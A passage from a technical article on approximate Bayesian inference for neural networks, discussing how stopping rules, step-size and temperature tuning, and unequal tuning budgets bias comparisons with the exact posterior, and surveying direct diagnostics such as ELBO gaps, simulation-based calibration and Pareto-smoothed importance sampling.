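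*Connecting the Dots* (2024) and *Microcanonical Langevin Ensembles* (2025) describe modern versions, which start several short chains from the members of a trained ensemble. Sampling can restore the uncertainty around each member that optimisation removed, but if the chains stay in separate regions, we still cannot tell from them how much posterior mass each region contains.

Researchers then have to decide how long to sample. Many use a fixed number of iterations or wait for a validation score to level off. Sommer, Schulte and colleagues (2026), in *Towards E-Value Based Stopping Rules for Bayesian Deep Ensembles*, propose a formal test instead. Let $L(w)$ be the likelihood of the whole validation set under weights $w$, and let $w_1$ be a baseline, such as the trained network. After each new sample, they update

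$$E_k = \prod_{j=2}^{k} \frac{L(w_j)}{L(w_1)}$$

and stop the chain once $E_k$ reaches $1/\alpha$, which is 100 for $\alpha = 0.01$. If the samples are independent and on average no better than the baseline, the probability of ever reaching this threshold is at most $\alpha$. They discard any chain that does not reach it within the budget.

The threshold is easy to reach with a large validation set. With 1,000 points, a single sample that beats the baseline by 0.0046 per point in log-likelihood is enough. The rule therefore stops when the samples have beaten the baseline, not when further sampling has ceased to help. The table gives the test log predictive density of the combined forecast, with the number of networks in brackets, using the trained network as the baseline:

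| Task | Trained ensemble | Stopped sampling | Full sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs (Imagenette) | −0.905 (16) | −0.755 (16) | −0.759 (1,600) |
| CIFAR-10 | −0.282 (32) | −0.251 (43) | −0.235 (3,200) |
| Bike sharing | 0.555 (16) | 0.727 (25) | 0.763 (16,000) |
| Income | −0.305 (16) | no samples kept | −0.300 (16,000) |

Stopping early saves a lot of computation, which may be worth the small loss in score if the goal is prediction. On the photographs there is no loss, even with only one sample from each chain. But a single sample contains no information about the spread around it, so we can't tell from the good score whether the chain was exploring its region properly.

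The test also favours samples near a peak. In a Gaussian posterior with $d$ dimensions, a typical draw has a log density about $d/2$ below the peak, because there is far more volume away from the peak than near it. A perfect sampler started at a trained network would therefore tend to move to weights that fit the training data less well. If those weights also fit the validation data less well, the rule would discard the chain. Sommer and colleagues acknowledge this objection, but accept a bias towards high-performing regions because they want good predictions from a small ensemble.

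The income task shows that this bias can also reduce predictive performance. No chain passed the test against the trained network, which was taken as a sign that sampling could not improve on the ensemble. Yet full sampling scored slightly higher than the ensemble, −0.300 against −0.305. The test scores each sample separately, and the early samples were individually worse than the trained networks. It therefore rejected chains that would have improved the combined forecast once their samples' forecasts were averaged.

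## How does tuning a learning rate on validation data bias the comparison?

In machine learning, "learning rate" usually means the step size of an optimiser or sampler. Statisticians also use the term for the likelihood exponent $\tau$, which controls how much weight a tempered posterior gives to the data. Researchers often choose either quantity by trying several values and keeping the one that gives the best predictions on validation data. The exponent determines which distribution a method targets, and the step size affects how closely the method approximates it. In both cases, the value that gives the best predictions may be a poor choice for approximating the exact posterior.

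### The step size is part of the approximation

When gradient descent minimises a simple bowl-shaped loss, any small enough step size leads to the same minimum, so the choice affects only the speed. A sampler's step size also affects the distribution of its samples. One update of SGLD is

$$w \leftarrow w + \frac{\epsilon}{2}\,\nabla \hat L(w) + \sqrt{\epsilon}\;\xi, \qquad \xi \sim \mathcal{N}(0, I),$$

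where $\nabla \hat L$ is the gradient of the log posterior, estimated from a random batch of data. Wenzel, Roth and colleagues (2020), in *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?*, describe two sources of error in samplers of this type. The estimated gradient is noisy, and the discrete steps only approximate the continuous path that would sample the posterior exactly.

For a Gaussian posterior, one can work out what these errors do at a finite step size. Take a direction in which the posterior has curvature $h$, and therefore variance $1/h$, and let $s^2$ be the variance of the noise in the batch gradient. After many updates, the samples have variance

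$$\frac{1}{h}\cdot\frac{1 + \epsilon s^2/4}{1 - \epsilon h/4}.$$

The batch noise gives the numerator and the discrete steps give the denominator, and both make the samples too spread out. A very small step leaves them not spread out enough, because a run of limited length has too little time to explore the flat directions. The table gives the standard deviation of the samples after 100,000 updates starting from the peak. It assumes $s^2 = 500h$, which is roughly right for a correct model when each batch holds 1/500 of the data.

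| Step size $\epsilon$ | Steep direction (exact value 0.10) | Flat direction (exact value 1.00) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.000001 | 0.10 | 0.31 |
| 0.00001 | 0.11 | 0.80 |
| 0.0001 | 0.15 | 1.01 |
| 0.001 | 0.37 | 1.06 |

The smallest step size gives less than a third of the correct spread in the flat direction, and the largest gives almost four times the correct spread in the steep direction. Picking a row by its validation score means choosing between different errors in the posterior by how they affect predictions.

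SWAG depends on the step size even more directly, because it adds no noise of its own. All the spread comes from the batch gradients. If the weights move by $\epsilon\,\nabla\hat L$ at each update, their variance settles at

$$\frac{\epsilon s^2}{h\,(2 - \epsilon h)} \approx 250\,\epsilon \quad \text{for } s^2 = 500h \text{ and small } \epsilon h.$$

Doubling the learning rate therefore doubles the variance. The curvature $h$ no longer appears in the formula, so the variance is about the same in steep and flat directions, although the exact posterior variances differ by a factor of 100 in the example. As the learning rate goes to zero, SWAG's distribution shrinks to a single point, whereas SGLD approaches the exact posterior if the run is long enough.

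### Choosing SWAG's learning rate by its score

Deshpande and colleagues tested what happens when the test score decides SWAG's learning rate. They used a linear regression instead of a neural network, so that they could compare each result with the exact posterior. The 500 observations came from a curve, but the model was a straight line:

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{data:} \quad & x \sim \mathcal{N}(0, 1), \quad y \mid x \sim \mathcal{N}(x^2 - 2x - 1,\; 0.5), \\
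\text{model:} \quad & y \mid x \sim \mathcal{N}(\theta_1 x + \theta_2,\; 0.5).
\end{aligned}$$

SWAG ran for 1,000 epochs, with the learning rate lowered after the first 750 to a constant 0.001, 0.01, 0.1, 1 or 10. It overestimated the posterior variance at all five values. The learning rate of 10 gave the highest log-likelihood on 10,000 test points but also the approximation furthest from the exact posterior.

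The 95% interval for the slope is [−1.96, −1.79] under the exact posterior and [−4.46, 0.74] under the SWAG approximation with the best score. The second interval is about 30 times as wide. If the approximation is Gaussian, the probability of a positive slope is about 8% under it and practically zero under the exact posterior.

The reason is the same as in the earlier example of a misspecified regression. There, $x^2$ averages 1 and is uncorrelated with $x$, so the best line is $-2x$, and its mean squared error is $2 + 0.5 = 2.5$. The model assumes a variance of 0.5. Raising the forecast variance to 2.5 would improve the expected score from about −3.07 to −1.88 per point, and in this model only extra uncertainty about the line can raise that variance.

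The exact posterior is overconfident here, since its interval excludes the best slope of −2. An interval that allowed for the real errors would be about 0.57 wide, roughly three times the width of the exact posterior's interval. SWAG's interval is nine times wider than that, so tuning by the score has not corrected the inference about the slope either.

Deshpande and colleagues chose the learning rate using the test points, but tuning on validation points from the same process would favour the same value. They describe the experiment as a teaching example and cite a 2022 paper by di Langosco, Fortuin and Strathmann as a case where researchers tuned a learning rate on held-out accuracy.

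### When tuning favours too little uncertainty

The straight line was too rigid for its data, so its errors were larger than the exact posterior implied. If a model is more flexible than the data need, the exact forecast can be wider than the errors require, and the Gaussian formula then favours a smaller variance. This happened in the cubic task of Yao and colleagues. A step-size search on such data would tend to select a setting that understates the uncertainty in the weights.

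As with early stopping, tuning the step size can select a narrow posterior when the validation data miss the sparse regions. If two step sizes give nearly the same forecasts at the validation points but very different uncertainty in a gap in the data, the choice between them depends on chance or small differences in the mean forecast.

*Benchmarking the Neural Linear Model for Regression* (Ober and Rasmussen, 2019) suggests how serious this bias can be. A neural linear model applies Bayesian linear regression to the outputs of a network's last hidden layer, so it has an exact posterior over the last layer's weights but single values for the other weights. Ober and Rasmussen used validation log-likelihood to choose the regularisation, learning rates and number of epochs for one version with two hidden layers. On the Energy dataset, its test log-likelihood was −0.69 with ordinary random splits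 and −95.79 with splits that put the test points in a gap between training inputs.

The second figure has a standard error of 52, so a few splits probably account for most of it. The way this version learns its features also contributed, since versions that treated the noise variance in a Bayesian way did much better. Still, the validation points did not cover the gap, so 50 rounds of tuning on them did not prevent the failure.

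The measure used for tuning matters as well. Staber and Da Veiga reported each method's best result by accuracy ($Q^2$) and its best by coverage, with a target of 0.95. On their first regression problem, the two choices could make the same method look very different:

| Method | Step size chosen by accuracy: $Q^2$ | Coverage | Step size chosen by coverage: $Q^2$ | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
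| SGLD | 0.96 | 0.71 | 0.93 | 0.97 |
| Preconditioned SGLD | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.29 | 0.94 |
| SGLD with cycles of 10 | 0.96 | 0.66 | 0.96 | 0.95 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.99 | 0.88 | 0.99 | 0.95 |

Tuning the learning rate for accuracy makes SGLD look overconfident and preconditioned SGLD look underconfident. Tuning it for coverage brings both methods close to the target coverage, but preconditioned SGLD then explains only 29% of the variance.

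Tuning on prediction does not always move an approximation away from the posterior. On Staber and Da Veiga's second problem, larger step sizes moved the samples further from the HMC reference in weight space but mostly brought their predictions closer to the reference predictions. This can happen when the exact posterior predicts well, but the validation score alone is not enough to tell whether it does.

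### Choosing the likelihood exponent by cross-validation

Setting the exponent of a tempered posterior to $\tau = 0$ gives the prior, and as $\tau$ grows the distribution collapses onto the maximum likelihood estimate. McLatchie, Fong and colleagues (2024) proved that forecasts hardly depend on the exponent once the posterior has concentrated, so choosing a compromise between these extremes by predictive score is usually an ill-defined problem. For example, suppose the earlier one-number model has a standard Gaussian prior, noise of variance 1 and a true mean of 1. With 1,000 observations, exponents of 0.1 and 10 give intervals for the mean that differ in width by a factor of ten, but the expected log scores differ by less than 0.0001.

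In small samples the exponent matters more, but cross-validation estimates it badly. McLatchie and colleagues simulated 1,000 datasets from this model and chose $\tau$ by leave-one-out cross-validation, which forecasts each observation from all the others. With few observations, it mostly chose either zero or infinity. An example with two observations shows why. The table gives the average log score when each observation is forecast from the other:

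| Observations | $\tau = 0$ (prior) | $\tau = 1$ (exact posterior) | $\tau = \infty$ (point estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 1.1 | −1.52 | −1.21 | −0.94 |
| −1.2 and 1.4 | −1.69 | −2.39 | −4.30 |

If two observations happen to fall close together, each predicts the other well, so cross-validation favors relying entirely on the data, but if they happen to fall far apart, it favors ignoring the data and using the prior. The exact posterior scores worse than the selected option in both cases, even though the model may be correct. As the sample grows, cross-validation selects the prior less often.

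McLatchie and colleagues also warn against concluding that a point estimate is always good enough. If a few coin tosses all come up heads, the maximum likelihood estimate gives tails a probability of zero, which is the worst possible forecast if tails comes next. In a coin-tossing simulation with 100 observations, the exponent still affected the forecasts for some datasets.

Ray, Avella Medina and Rush (2026), in *Statistical Guarantees for Data-driven Posterior Tempering*, followed the chosen exponent as the sample grew from 100 to 5,000. They simulated a linear regression with two measured inputs and, in the misspecified case, a third input that the model leaves out. They chose the exponent in several ways for each of 1,000 simulated datasets. Bayesian cross-validation, which maximises the leave-one-out log score, behaved differently in the two cases:

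- In the correct model, about half of the chosen exponents were effectively infinite in large samples. The rest shrank towards zero, roughly in proportion to $n^{-0.63}$, where $n$ is the sample size.
- In the misspecified model, the exponents shrank almost exactly in proportion to $1/n$.

The Gaussian formula explains the second result. The missing input raises the error variance from 1 to 2, but the model assumes 1. The posterior can supply the missing predictive variance only by staying wide, however many observations there are. Its variance for each coefficient is about $1/(\tau n + 1)$, so $\tau n$ must stay roughly constant as $n$ grows. For this design, the expected score is highest when $\tau n$ is about 1.5. With 5,000 observations, each coefficient then has a posterior standard deviation of about 0.63, compared with 0.014 at $\tau = 1$ and about 0.02 for a model that uses the correct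 error variance.

Ray and colleagues fitted three versions of a standard wage regression to subsamples of real data from a 1988 survey of the wages of 28,155 men. Here Bayesian cross-validation chose the opposite extreme, an effectively infinite exponent, for every version, so it discarded all the uncertainty about the coefficients. SafeBayes, which restricts the exponent to at most 1 and minimises a cumulative prediction loss, almost always chose values near 1. The chosen exponent can therefore depend more on the tuning method than on the data.

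These results don't carry over directly to neural networks. McLatchie and colleagues assume concentration around a single parameter value, and Ray and colleagues assume a unique maximum likelihood estimate, but the symmetries of neural networks rule out both. The simulations still show that cross-validation can select an exponent far from 1, even in simple models where exact inference is possible.

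### The cold posterior effect

In neural networks, the debate over the exponent has centred on the cold posterior effect. Wenzel and colleagues raised the whole posterior, including the prior, to a power:

$$p_T(w \mid \mathcal{D}) \propto \big[\,p(\mathcal{D} \mid w)\,p(w)\,\big]^{1/T}.$$

The temperature $T$ is 1 for the exact posterior, and a posterior with $T < 1$ is called cold. Cooling raises the likelihood to the power $1/T$ and, with a Gaussian prior, multiplies the prior variance by $T$. Lowering the temperature to 0.1 is therefore like counting every observation ten times and dividing the prior variance by ten.

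Wenzel and colleagues sampled from the posterior of a ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 and found that the exact posterior (temperature 1) predicted worse than a single trained network. Temperatures below 0.1 clearly improved accuracy and log-likelihood, even down to 0.0001, and colder posteriors were also better calibrated. For a text classifier trained on film reviews, the best temperatures were between about 0.01 and 0.2. A temperature of 0.01 makes every standard deviation of a Gaussian posterior ten times too small, so a search over temperatures would have selected a much narrower distribution than the exact posterior.

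Many researchers had already used cold posteriors, sometimes by accident. Wenzel and colleagues list four earlier papers that used stochastic-gradient samplers at temperatures from 1/5 to below 1/1,000. In one, the temperature came from a programming mistake, and in another, the original code tempered the posterior unintentionally. Such mistakes are hard to notice when they improve the test score.

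Variational methods often make the same change by shrinking the KL penalty. With a weight $\lambda$ on the penalty, the objective is

$$\mathbb{E}_q\big[\log p(\mathcal{D} \mid w)\big] - \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}\big(q \,\|\, p(w)\big) = \lambda\Big\{\mathbb{E}_q\big[\tfrac{1}{\lambda}\log p(\mathcal{D} \mid w)\big] - \mathrm{KL}\big(q \,\|\, p(w)\big)\Big\}.$$

The expression in braces is the ordinary objective for a posterior whose likelihood is raised to the power $1/\lambda$. Published values of $\lambda$ range from 1/2 down to 0.00001. If one method uses a tuned $\lambda$ and another uses $\lambda = 1$, they are approximating different distributions, so we can't tell from their scores which approximation is more accurate.

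A faulty sampler is one possible explanation for the effect. In the Gaussian calculation for SGLD, a temperature of $T$ replaces the 1 in the numerator $1 + \epsilon s^2/4$ with $T$, so a lower temperature can cancel some of the excess spread that batch noise causes. Wenzel and colleagues argued against this explanation using new diagnostics and a comparison on small networks, where their sampler agreed closely with HMC. The best temperature in that comparison was 1, as expected for data drawn from the prior.

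Izmailov and colleagues traced the image result to data augmentation, which trains the network on randomly altered copies of the images. When they ran Wenzel and colleagues' code without augmentation, the effect disappeared. They suggest that augmentation effectively adds data, so the posterior should be narrower than one that counts each image once. But randomly altering the inputs has no clear interpretation as a likelihood, so it is unclear what the exact posterior should be with augmentation.

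Altered images can't explain the result for film reviews. Izmailov and colleagues used HMC on the same text classifier at six temperatures from 0.03 to 10 and found the best accuracy and log-likelihood at 1. Slightly colder posteriors had a lower calibration error, so tuning on that measure would have selected a different temperature. They ran only one chain of 40 samples at each temperature, much less sampling than in their main experiments. They also found that colder posteriors did better on noisy test images. Tuning on noisy validation images could therefore favour a cold posterior even where tuning on clean images would not.

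Later work has found more than one cause of the cold posterior effect. Laurence Aitchison had proposed that the way people build image datasets could cause it. If a dataset keeps an image only when three people independently give it the same label, the probability of that label appearing is proportional to $p^3$, where $p$ is the probability that one person gives it. The correct likelihood would then resemble the usual one raised to the third power. *Cold Posteriors through PAC-Bayes* (2022) points out that this curation explains only part of the effect. *Disentangling the Roles of Curation, Data-Augmentation and the Prior* (2021) reproduced the effect with any one of curation, augmentation or an unsuitable prior.

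*On Cold Posteriors of Probabilistic Neural Networks* (2024) argues that a cold posterior effect always implies underfitting, meaning that the exact posterior fits the data less closely than it should for good prediction. This is consistent with all three causes, each of which makes the stated model give the data too little weight. A researcher could respond by changing the prior or likelihood and then approximating the new posterior. Tuning the temperature also changes the model, but papers often describe the result as an approximation to the original posterior.

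McLatchie and colleagues suggest their result shows that the cold posterior effect extends well beyond neural networks. The connection seems looser than that, because Wenzel and colleagues found that raising the exponent improved the score substantially rather than leaving it flat. The two findings are compatible if the exact posterior of a large network has not concentrated enough for the exponent to stop mattering.

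### How much does the best of several settings gain by chance?

Trying more settings improves the best validation score even if all the settings are equally good. Each score contains some random error, and the highest score usually has a favourable one. If $k$ scores have independent Gaussian errors with the same standard error, the highest exceeds the true value on average by the following number of standard errors:

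| Number of settings | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected gain | 0 | 0.56 | 1.16 | 1.54 | 1.87 | 2.25 |

If the log densities of 500 validation points have a standard deviation of 1, their mean has a standard error of 0.045. The best of ten equally good settings then appears better than it is by 0.069 on average, and the best of 20 by 0.084.

These figures are upper limits for most real searches, because all the settings are scored on the same validation points, and shared errors don't affect which setting scores highest. If every pair of scores has correlation $\rho$, the gain is multiplied by $\sqrt{1-\rho}$. With a correlation of 0.9, the best of ten settings gains only 0.022.

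This luck disappears when researchers score the selected setting on a separate test set. But settings usually differ in quality, and a longer search also finds settings that really do predict better. Suppose the true scores vary between settings with standard deviation $\delta$, and the independent errors in the validation scores have standard deviation $\sigma$. If $E_k$ is the expected gain from the table, the best of $k$ settings exceeds the average setting by

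$$\underbrace{E_k\sqrt{\delta^2 + \sigma^2}}_{\text{on the validation set}} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \underbrace{E_k\,\frac{\delta^2}{\sqrt{\delta^2 + \sigma^2}}}_{\text{on new data}}.$$

If two methods are equally good on average, but one is tuned over ten settings and the other over 50, then with $\delta = 0.03$ and $\sigma = 0.04$ the second scores about 0.036 higher on the validation set and about 0.013 higher on a fresh test set. The test-set advantage is a real improvement in prediction, but it comes from the longer search and not from a better inference method.

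### Unequal tuning in published benchmarks

Published comparisons often try more settings for some methods than for others. When Izmailov and colleagues compared approximations with HMC on CIFAR-10, they considered seven step sizes for the stochastic-gradient samplers. For SGHMC, they combined each step size with three momentum values, giving 21 settings. SGLD has no momentum, so it had seven. If all the settings were equally good and their errors independent, the best validation score would on average exceed the true value by 1.89 standard errors for SGHMC and 1.35 for SGLD.

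This inequality probably has little effect, because many of the settings would have been clearly worse than the best one. The selection criterion may matter more. Izmailov and colleagues kept the setting with the highest validation accuracy for each sampler and then measured its distance from HMC. Their results therefore describe the most accurate version of each sampler they tried, and a less accurate step size might have been closer to HMC.

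They also tuned the prior variance for some methods, which changes the exact posterior. On CIFAR-10, HMC and SGLD both used a prior variance of 1/5. On the film reviews, HMC used 1/40 and SGLD used 1/5, so the two samplers were approximating different posteriors. Comparing their accuracy on that task therefore shows only which combination of prior and sampler predicts better.

Staber and Da Veiga varied the number of settings per method even more. The Laplace approximation had a single setting, most methods had ten step sizes, the cyclical samplers had 30 combinations of step size and cycle length, and dropout had 50 combinations of step size and dropout rate. They selected the best results directly on the test data, although they averaged over 500 training sets, so luck had little effect. The Laplace approximation's coverage of 0.99 looks worse than the 0.94 or 0.95 that several samplers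 reached, but those samplers were run at several step sizes, which gave them more chances to match the target coverage. Dropout had the worst overall performance on the first problem despite having the most settings.

Ober and Rasmussen measured the effect of tuning by repeating their experiments with reasonable default settings. For each of the two-layer models, leaving out the tuning significantly lowered the test log-likelihood on at least one dataset. Inference over the last layer is exact with or without tuning, so the improvement must come from different features, priors or noise estimates, not from better inference.

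The tuning budgets also differed between models, and an equal search might have changed their ranking. Most versions had 50 rounds of Bayesian optimisation, an automated search that uses earlier results to decide which settings to try next, but one had a grid of ten learning rates with early stopping. Among the two-layer versions that treat the noise variance in a Bayesian way, the one with the larger search had the better average rank among ten models (3.29 against 3.71), but the difference was not statistically significant. Variational inference and dropout had no tuning at all, and often came close to the tuned models.

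Trying the same number of settings for every method, and scoring them on the same validation data, makes a comparison of predictions fairer. But the comparison still doesn't measure how closely each method approximates the posterior, because each method's settings were chosen because they predicted best.

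## How can closeness to the posterior be tested directly?

Several tests of closeness to the posterior don't require a long HMC run. They use a model, dataset or quantity for which the exact posterior's behaviour is known in advance. Each test fails to detect some kinds of error.

### Models with a known posterior

The simplest test runs an inference method on a model for which Bayes' rule has a closed form. For linear regression with input matrix $X$, noise variance $\sigma^2$ and prior variance $\alpha^2$, the exact posterior is Gaussian with

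$$\Sigma = \Big(\tfrac{1}{\sigma^2}X^\top X + \tfrac{1}{\alpha^2} I\Big)^{-1}, \qquad \mu = \tfrac{1}{\sigma^2}\,\Sigma X^\top y.$$

One can then compute the distance between the approximation and the posterior, as Deshpande and colleagues did with the 2-Wasserstein distance. This distance reflects errors in the mean, width and correlations, and the reference posterior has no sampling error.

The closed form also shows how much error to expect from a correct implementation. Variational inference with independent Gaussians gives each coefficient the standard deviation it would have if the other coefficients were known. For two coefficients with a posterior correlation of 0.9, that is $\sqrt{1 - 0.9^2} \approx 0.44$ times the exact posterior standard deviation. A ratio of 0.30 therefore suggests a programming error or unfinished training, because the method's own limitation only explains a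 drop to 0.44.

Passing this test is only weak evidence that a method approximates a neural network's posterior well. The Laplace approximation is exact for linear regression, where the posterior is Gaussian, so it passes however badly it does on other models. A neural linear model, in which only the last layer's weights are uncertain, extends the test to features that a network has learned, but its posterior is still Gaussian, with a single peak.

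### Data drawn from the network's own prior

A second approach keeps the network but uses simulated data. One draws weights from the prior, computes the network's outputs at some inputs and adds noise of the kind the model assumes, so the model is correct by construction.

Test log-likelihood averaged over many such datasets measures how closely an approximation's forecast matches the exact one, as explained in the discussion of correct models. This requires running inference again for every dataset.

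The test covers only functions typical of the prior. A real dataset may come from a function that is very improbable under the prior, and a method that works well on simulated data may fail on such a dataset.

### The gap between the evidence and its lower bound

With some methods, a single simulated dataset is enough to estimate the KL divergence from the approximation to the posterior over weights. The estimate rests on the identity behind variational inference, which follows from the definition of the divergence and Bayes' rule:

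$$\begin{aligned}
\mathrm{KL}\big(q \,\|\, p(w \mid \mathcal{D})\big) &= \mathbb{E}_q\big[\log q(w) - \log p(w \mid \mathcal{D})\big] \\
&= \mathbb{E}_q\big[\log q(w) - \log p(\mathcal{D} \mid w) - \log p(w)\big] + \log p(\mathcal{D}) \\
&= \log p(\mathcal{D}) - \underbrace{\Big\{\mathbb{E}_q\big[\log p(\mathcal{D} \mid w)\big] - \mathrm{KL}\big(q \,\|\, p(w)\big)\Big\}}_{\text{evidence lower bound}}.
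\end{aligned}$$

Here $p(\mathcal{D})$ is the marginal likelihood, or evidence. The term in braces is the usual variational objective, called the evidence lower bound (ELBO) because the divergence on the left is never negative.

Rochussen and Fortuin used this gap to compare variational methods in *Amortising Inference and Meta-Learning Priors in Neural Networks* (February 2026). Their network had one input, two hidden layers of 20 ReLU units and one output. They drew a function from its prior, evaluated it at a few dozen inputs between −4 and 4, and added noise with standard deviation 0.1. They estimated the evidence by averaging the likelihood over 10 million draws from the prior, and each ELBO from 10,000 draws from the approximation. They repeated this for 40 assumed noise levels between 0.01 and 10, with four runs of each method.

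Their own method, the Bayesian neural network process (BNNP), computes each layer's posterior by linear regression on artificial targets, given sampled weights for the earlier layers. Global inducing-point inference is similar but uses only ten artificial data points. The other methods fit one Gaussian to all the weights:

| Method | Correlations it can represent | Result |
|---|---|---|
| BNNP | Within units, and between layers | Close to the exact posterior |
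| Global inducing points | Within and between layers | Less sensitive to low noise than the Gaussians |
| Independent Gaussians | None | Gap grows markedly as the assumed noise falls |
| Gaussians correlated within units or within layers | Within units or layers | Gap grows markedly as the assumed noise falls |
| Fully correlated Gaussian | All pairs of weights | Very poor |

The last row is surprising because a fully correlated Gaussian can match any independent one, so at its optimum its gap can't be larger than theirs. Poor optimisation may be part of the reason. This Gaussian has roughly 100,000 covariance entries, but Rochussen and Fortuin trained it for the same 20,000 steps as the others and started it at a tenth of the learning rate they used for the other Gaussians.

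Some of the gap may also be harmless, because an approximation that captures only one of the posterior's $(20!)^2$ equivalent copies can have a gap of $2\log 20! \approx 85$ and still make the same predictions as the full posterior. Lower noise sharpens the peaks and separates the copies, which could explain part of the gap's growth.

The evidence estimate is least reliable at low noise. Suppose the data narrow five independent directions to a tenth of their prior width. About one prior draw in 100,000 then lands in the narrowed region, so 10 million draws include about 100 useful ones. With ten such directions, the same number of draws would probably include none. The estimated evidence would be much too low, and every method would look closer to the posterior than it is.

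The ranking would survive, however, because the evidence is the same for every method and cancels:

$$\mathrm{KL}\big(q_1 \,\|\, p(w \mid \mathcal{D})\big) - \mathrm{KL}\big(q_2 \,\|\, p(w \mid \mathcal{D})\big) = \mathrm{ELBO}(q_2) - \mathrm{ELBO}(q_1).$$

This also holds for real data if both methods use the same prior, likelihood and training set. It requires a formula for the density $q(w)$, so it does not apply to methods that supply only samples, such as HMC, dropout and deep ensembles.

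### Simulation-based calibration

Simulation-based calibration needs only samples. It proceeds as follows:

1. Draw weights $\tilde w$ from the prior.
2. Use them to simulate a training set.
3. Run the inference method on that set and draw $L$ independent samples from the approximate posterior.
4. Pick a numerical quantity $g(w)$, such as the network's output at one input, and count how many samples have a smaller value than $g(\tilde w)$. This count is the rank of $\tilde w$.
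5. Repeat with new weights and data, and check whether all ranks from 0 to $L$ are equally common.

Given the simulated data, $\tilde w$ is a draw from the exact posterior. If the approximation's samples also come from the exact posterior, $\tilde w$ is equally likely to have any rank among them. Too many extreme ranks mean that the approximation is too narrow, and too many central ranks mean that it is too wide. For a Gaussian quantity, if the approximation's standard deviation is half the correct value, about 41% of the ranks fall in the outermost tenth (5% at each end).

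For networks, the main obstacle is computation, since every repetition requires a full run of inference. A thousand repetitions take 17 hours for a one-minute fit, but would take about 33 years for one chain from Izmailov and colleagues' image-classifier experiment on the same hardware.

The test is much more practical for inference networks that learn to map any dataset to a posterior. *Simulation-Based Inference for Cluster Cosmology with Set-Based Neural Network Architectures* (2026) applies the test to a network that estimates cosmological parameters, and finds good calibration with a barely noticeable tendency towards overconfidence.

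Uniform ranks do not prove that the posterior is right. A method that ignores the data and returns the prior passes the test for every quantity that depends only on the weights, because $\tilde w$ also came from the prior. *Simulation-Based Calibration Checking for Bayesian Computation* (2022) shows that errors on different datasets can cancel, and recommends quantities that also depend on the data, especially the likelihood. In the one-number model used earlier, with prior and noise variances of 1, the true parameter has a higher likelihood than a random prior draw about 70% of the time, so ranking by likelihood detects the error. The paper proves that for any wrong posterior some data-dependent quantity will fail the test, but finding it may be hard.

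Chen, Bansal and Scott (2025), in *CoLT*, point out that testing each weight separately loses power in high dimensions because one must allow for chance failures. With 2,000 weights and a 5% threshold, about 100 would fail even under perfect inference. Separate tests can also miss errors in how the weights vary together.

Chen and colleagues' alternative trains a network to find, for each dataset, the point around which the approximation and the posterior differ most. It then ranks the true parameters by their distance from that point. TARP, an older test, requires the researcher to choose reference points or draw them at random.

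In a toy problem, Chen and colleagues blurred a thin, tree-shaped posterior with Gaussian noise. At a noise standard deviation of 0.015, their test detected the error in 88% of trials, while a classifier trained to tell true from approximate samples never did. At 0.04, the figures were 100% and 6.5%. TARP and simulation-based calibration detected the error somewhat more often than the classifier, but far less often than Chen and colleagues' test. A thin posterior is a favourable case for a test for local differences. Applying the test to a Bayesian neural network would also require inference on many simulated datasets.

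For networks, it is better to test outputs than weights, because single weights can have extreme ranks even when the forecasts are perfect, just as they can fail R-hat. Even with outputs, the test measures average behaviour over simulated datasets and does not guarantee that the posterior for the real dataset is accurate.

### Pareto-smoothed importance sampling

A diagnostic that works on the real dataset, without simulation, uses the importance ratios

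$$r_s = \frac{p(\mathcal{D} \mid w_s)\,p(w_s)}{q(w_s)}, \qquad w_s \sim q.$$

If $q$ is the exact posterior, all the ratios are equal. If $q$ gives too little probability to some region, the few samples that land there have very large ratios. In *Yes, but Did It Work?*, Yao and colleagues proposed checking variational inference by fitting a generalised Pareto distribution, a standard model for heavy tails, to the largest ratios and reporting its shape parameter $\hat k$. With 1,000 samples, the usual rule is to use the largest 95 ratios.

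A larger $\hat k$ means a heavier tail. The ratios have finite variance if $k$ is below 0.5. According to *Pareto Smoothed Importance Sampling* (2015), reweighting the samples by smoothed ratios can still give useful estimates when $k$ is between 0.5 and about 0.7, but the estimates are unreliable above 0.7.

For a one-dimensional Gaussian posterior, one can calculate $k$. If the approximation has $s < 1$ times the exact standard deviation, then $k = 1 - s^2$:

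| Approximate standard deviation / exact | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $k$ | 0.19 | 0.51 | 0.75 |

$\hat k$ can stay low when $q$ is too wide, because the importance ratios are then bounded. It can also stay low when $q$ matches one peak of the posterior and misses the others, because no samples land on the missed peaks, where the ratios would be large.

High dimension causes the opposite problem. The ratio for a whole network multiplies the contributions of all its directions, so many small errors build up. Suppose an approximation has 90% of the correct standard deviation in every direction and the directions are independent. The table shows how far the largest one in a thousand ratios exceed the median:

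| Number of weights | 1 | 500 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratio to the median, at least | 2.7 | about 20,000 | more than $10^{18}$ |

In theory $k$ is 0.19 in all three cases, but with any practical number of samples the larger networks would give a $\hat k$ well above 0.7. Yet shrinking the spread of each weight by a tenth might hardly change the predictions. A high $\hat k$ for a large network is therefore weak evidence that its predictions are far from those of the exact posterior.

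Even in smaller problems, the diagnostic can fail to show how accurate a particular estimate is. *Variational Inference for Acceleration of SN Ia Photometric Distance Estimation with BayeSN* (2024) reports that $\hat k$ did not correlate with errors in the estimated distances to supernovae. Testing small blocks separately reduces the dimension. *Fast Variational Boosting for Latent Variable Models* (2025) does this in models where each observation has its own hidden variables, and accepts the approximation for a block if $\hat k$ is below 0.7. A network's weights are harder to divide into such blocks, because every observation depends on all of them.

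### Comparing functions instead of weights

Hidden units can swap places without changing the network's function, so comparing weights directly can make equivalent networks look different. Averaging weights across samples can also mislead. If two units have incoming weights 1 and 5 in one sample and 5 and 1 in an equivalent sample, averaging gives both units a weight of 3, and the resulting network usually computes a different function.

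Aligning the posterior samples removes some of this ambiguity. *On the Epistemic Uncertainty of Overparametrized Neural Networks* (2026) matches each sample's units to those of the previous sample by solving an assignment problem, to track units that change places along a chain. *A Symmetry-Aware Exploration of Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors* (2023) also standardises each unit's scale before sorting the units. Alignment is useful if the weights themselves matter, but different weights can still give nearly the same function when a network has more units than it needs.

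A comparison of functions avoids the problem. One chooses inputs $x_1, \dots, x_m$ and represents each sampled network by its outputs,

$$\big(f(x_1; w), \dots, f(x_m; w)\big).$$

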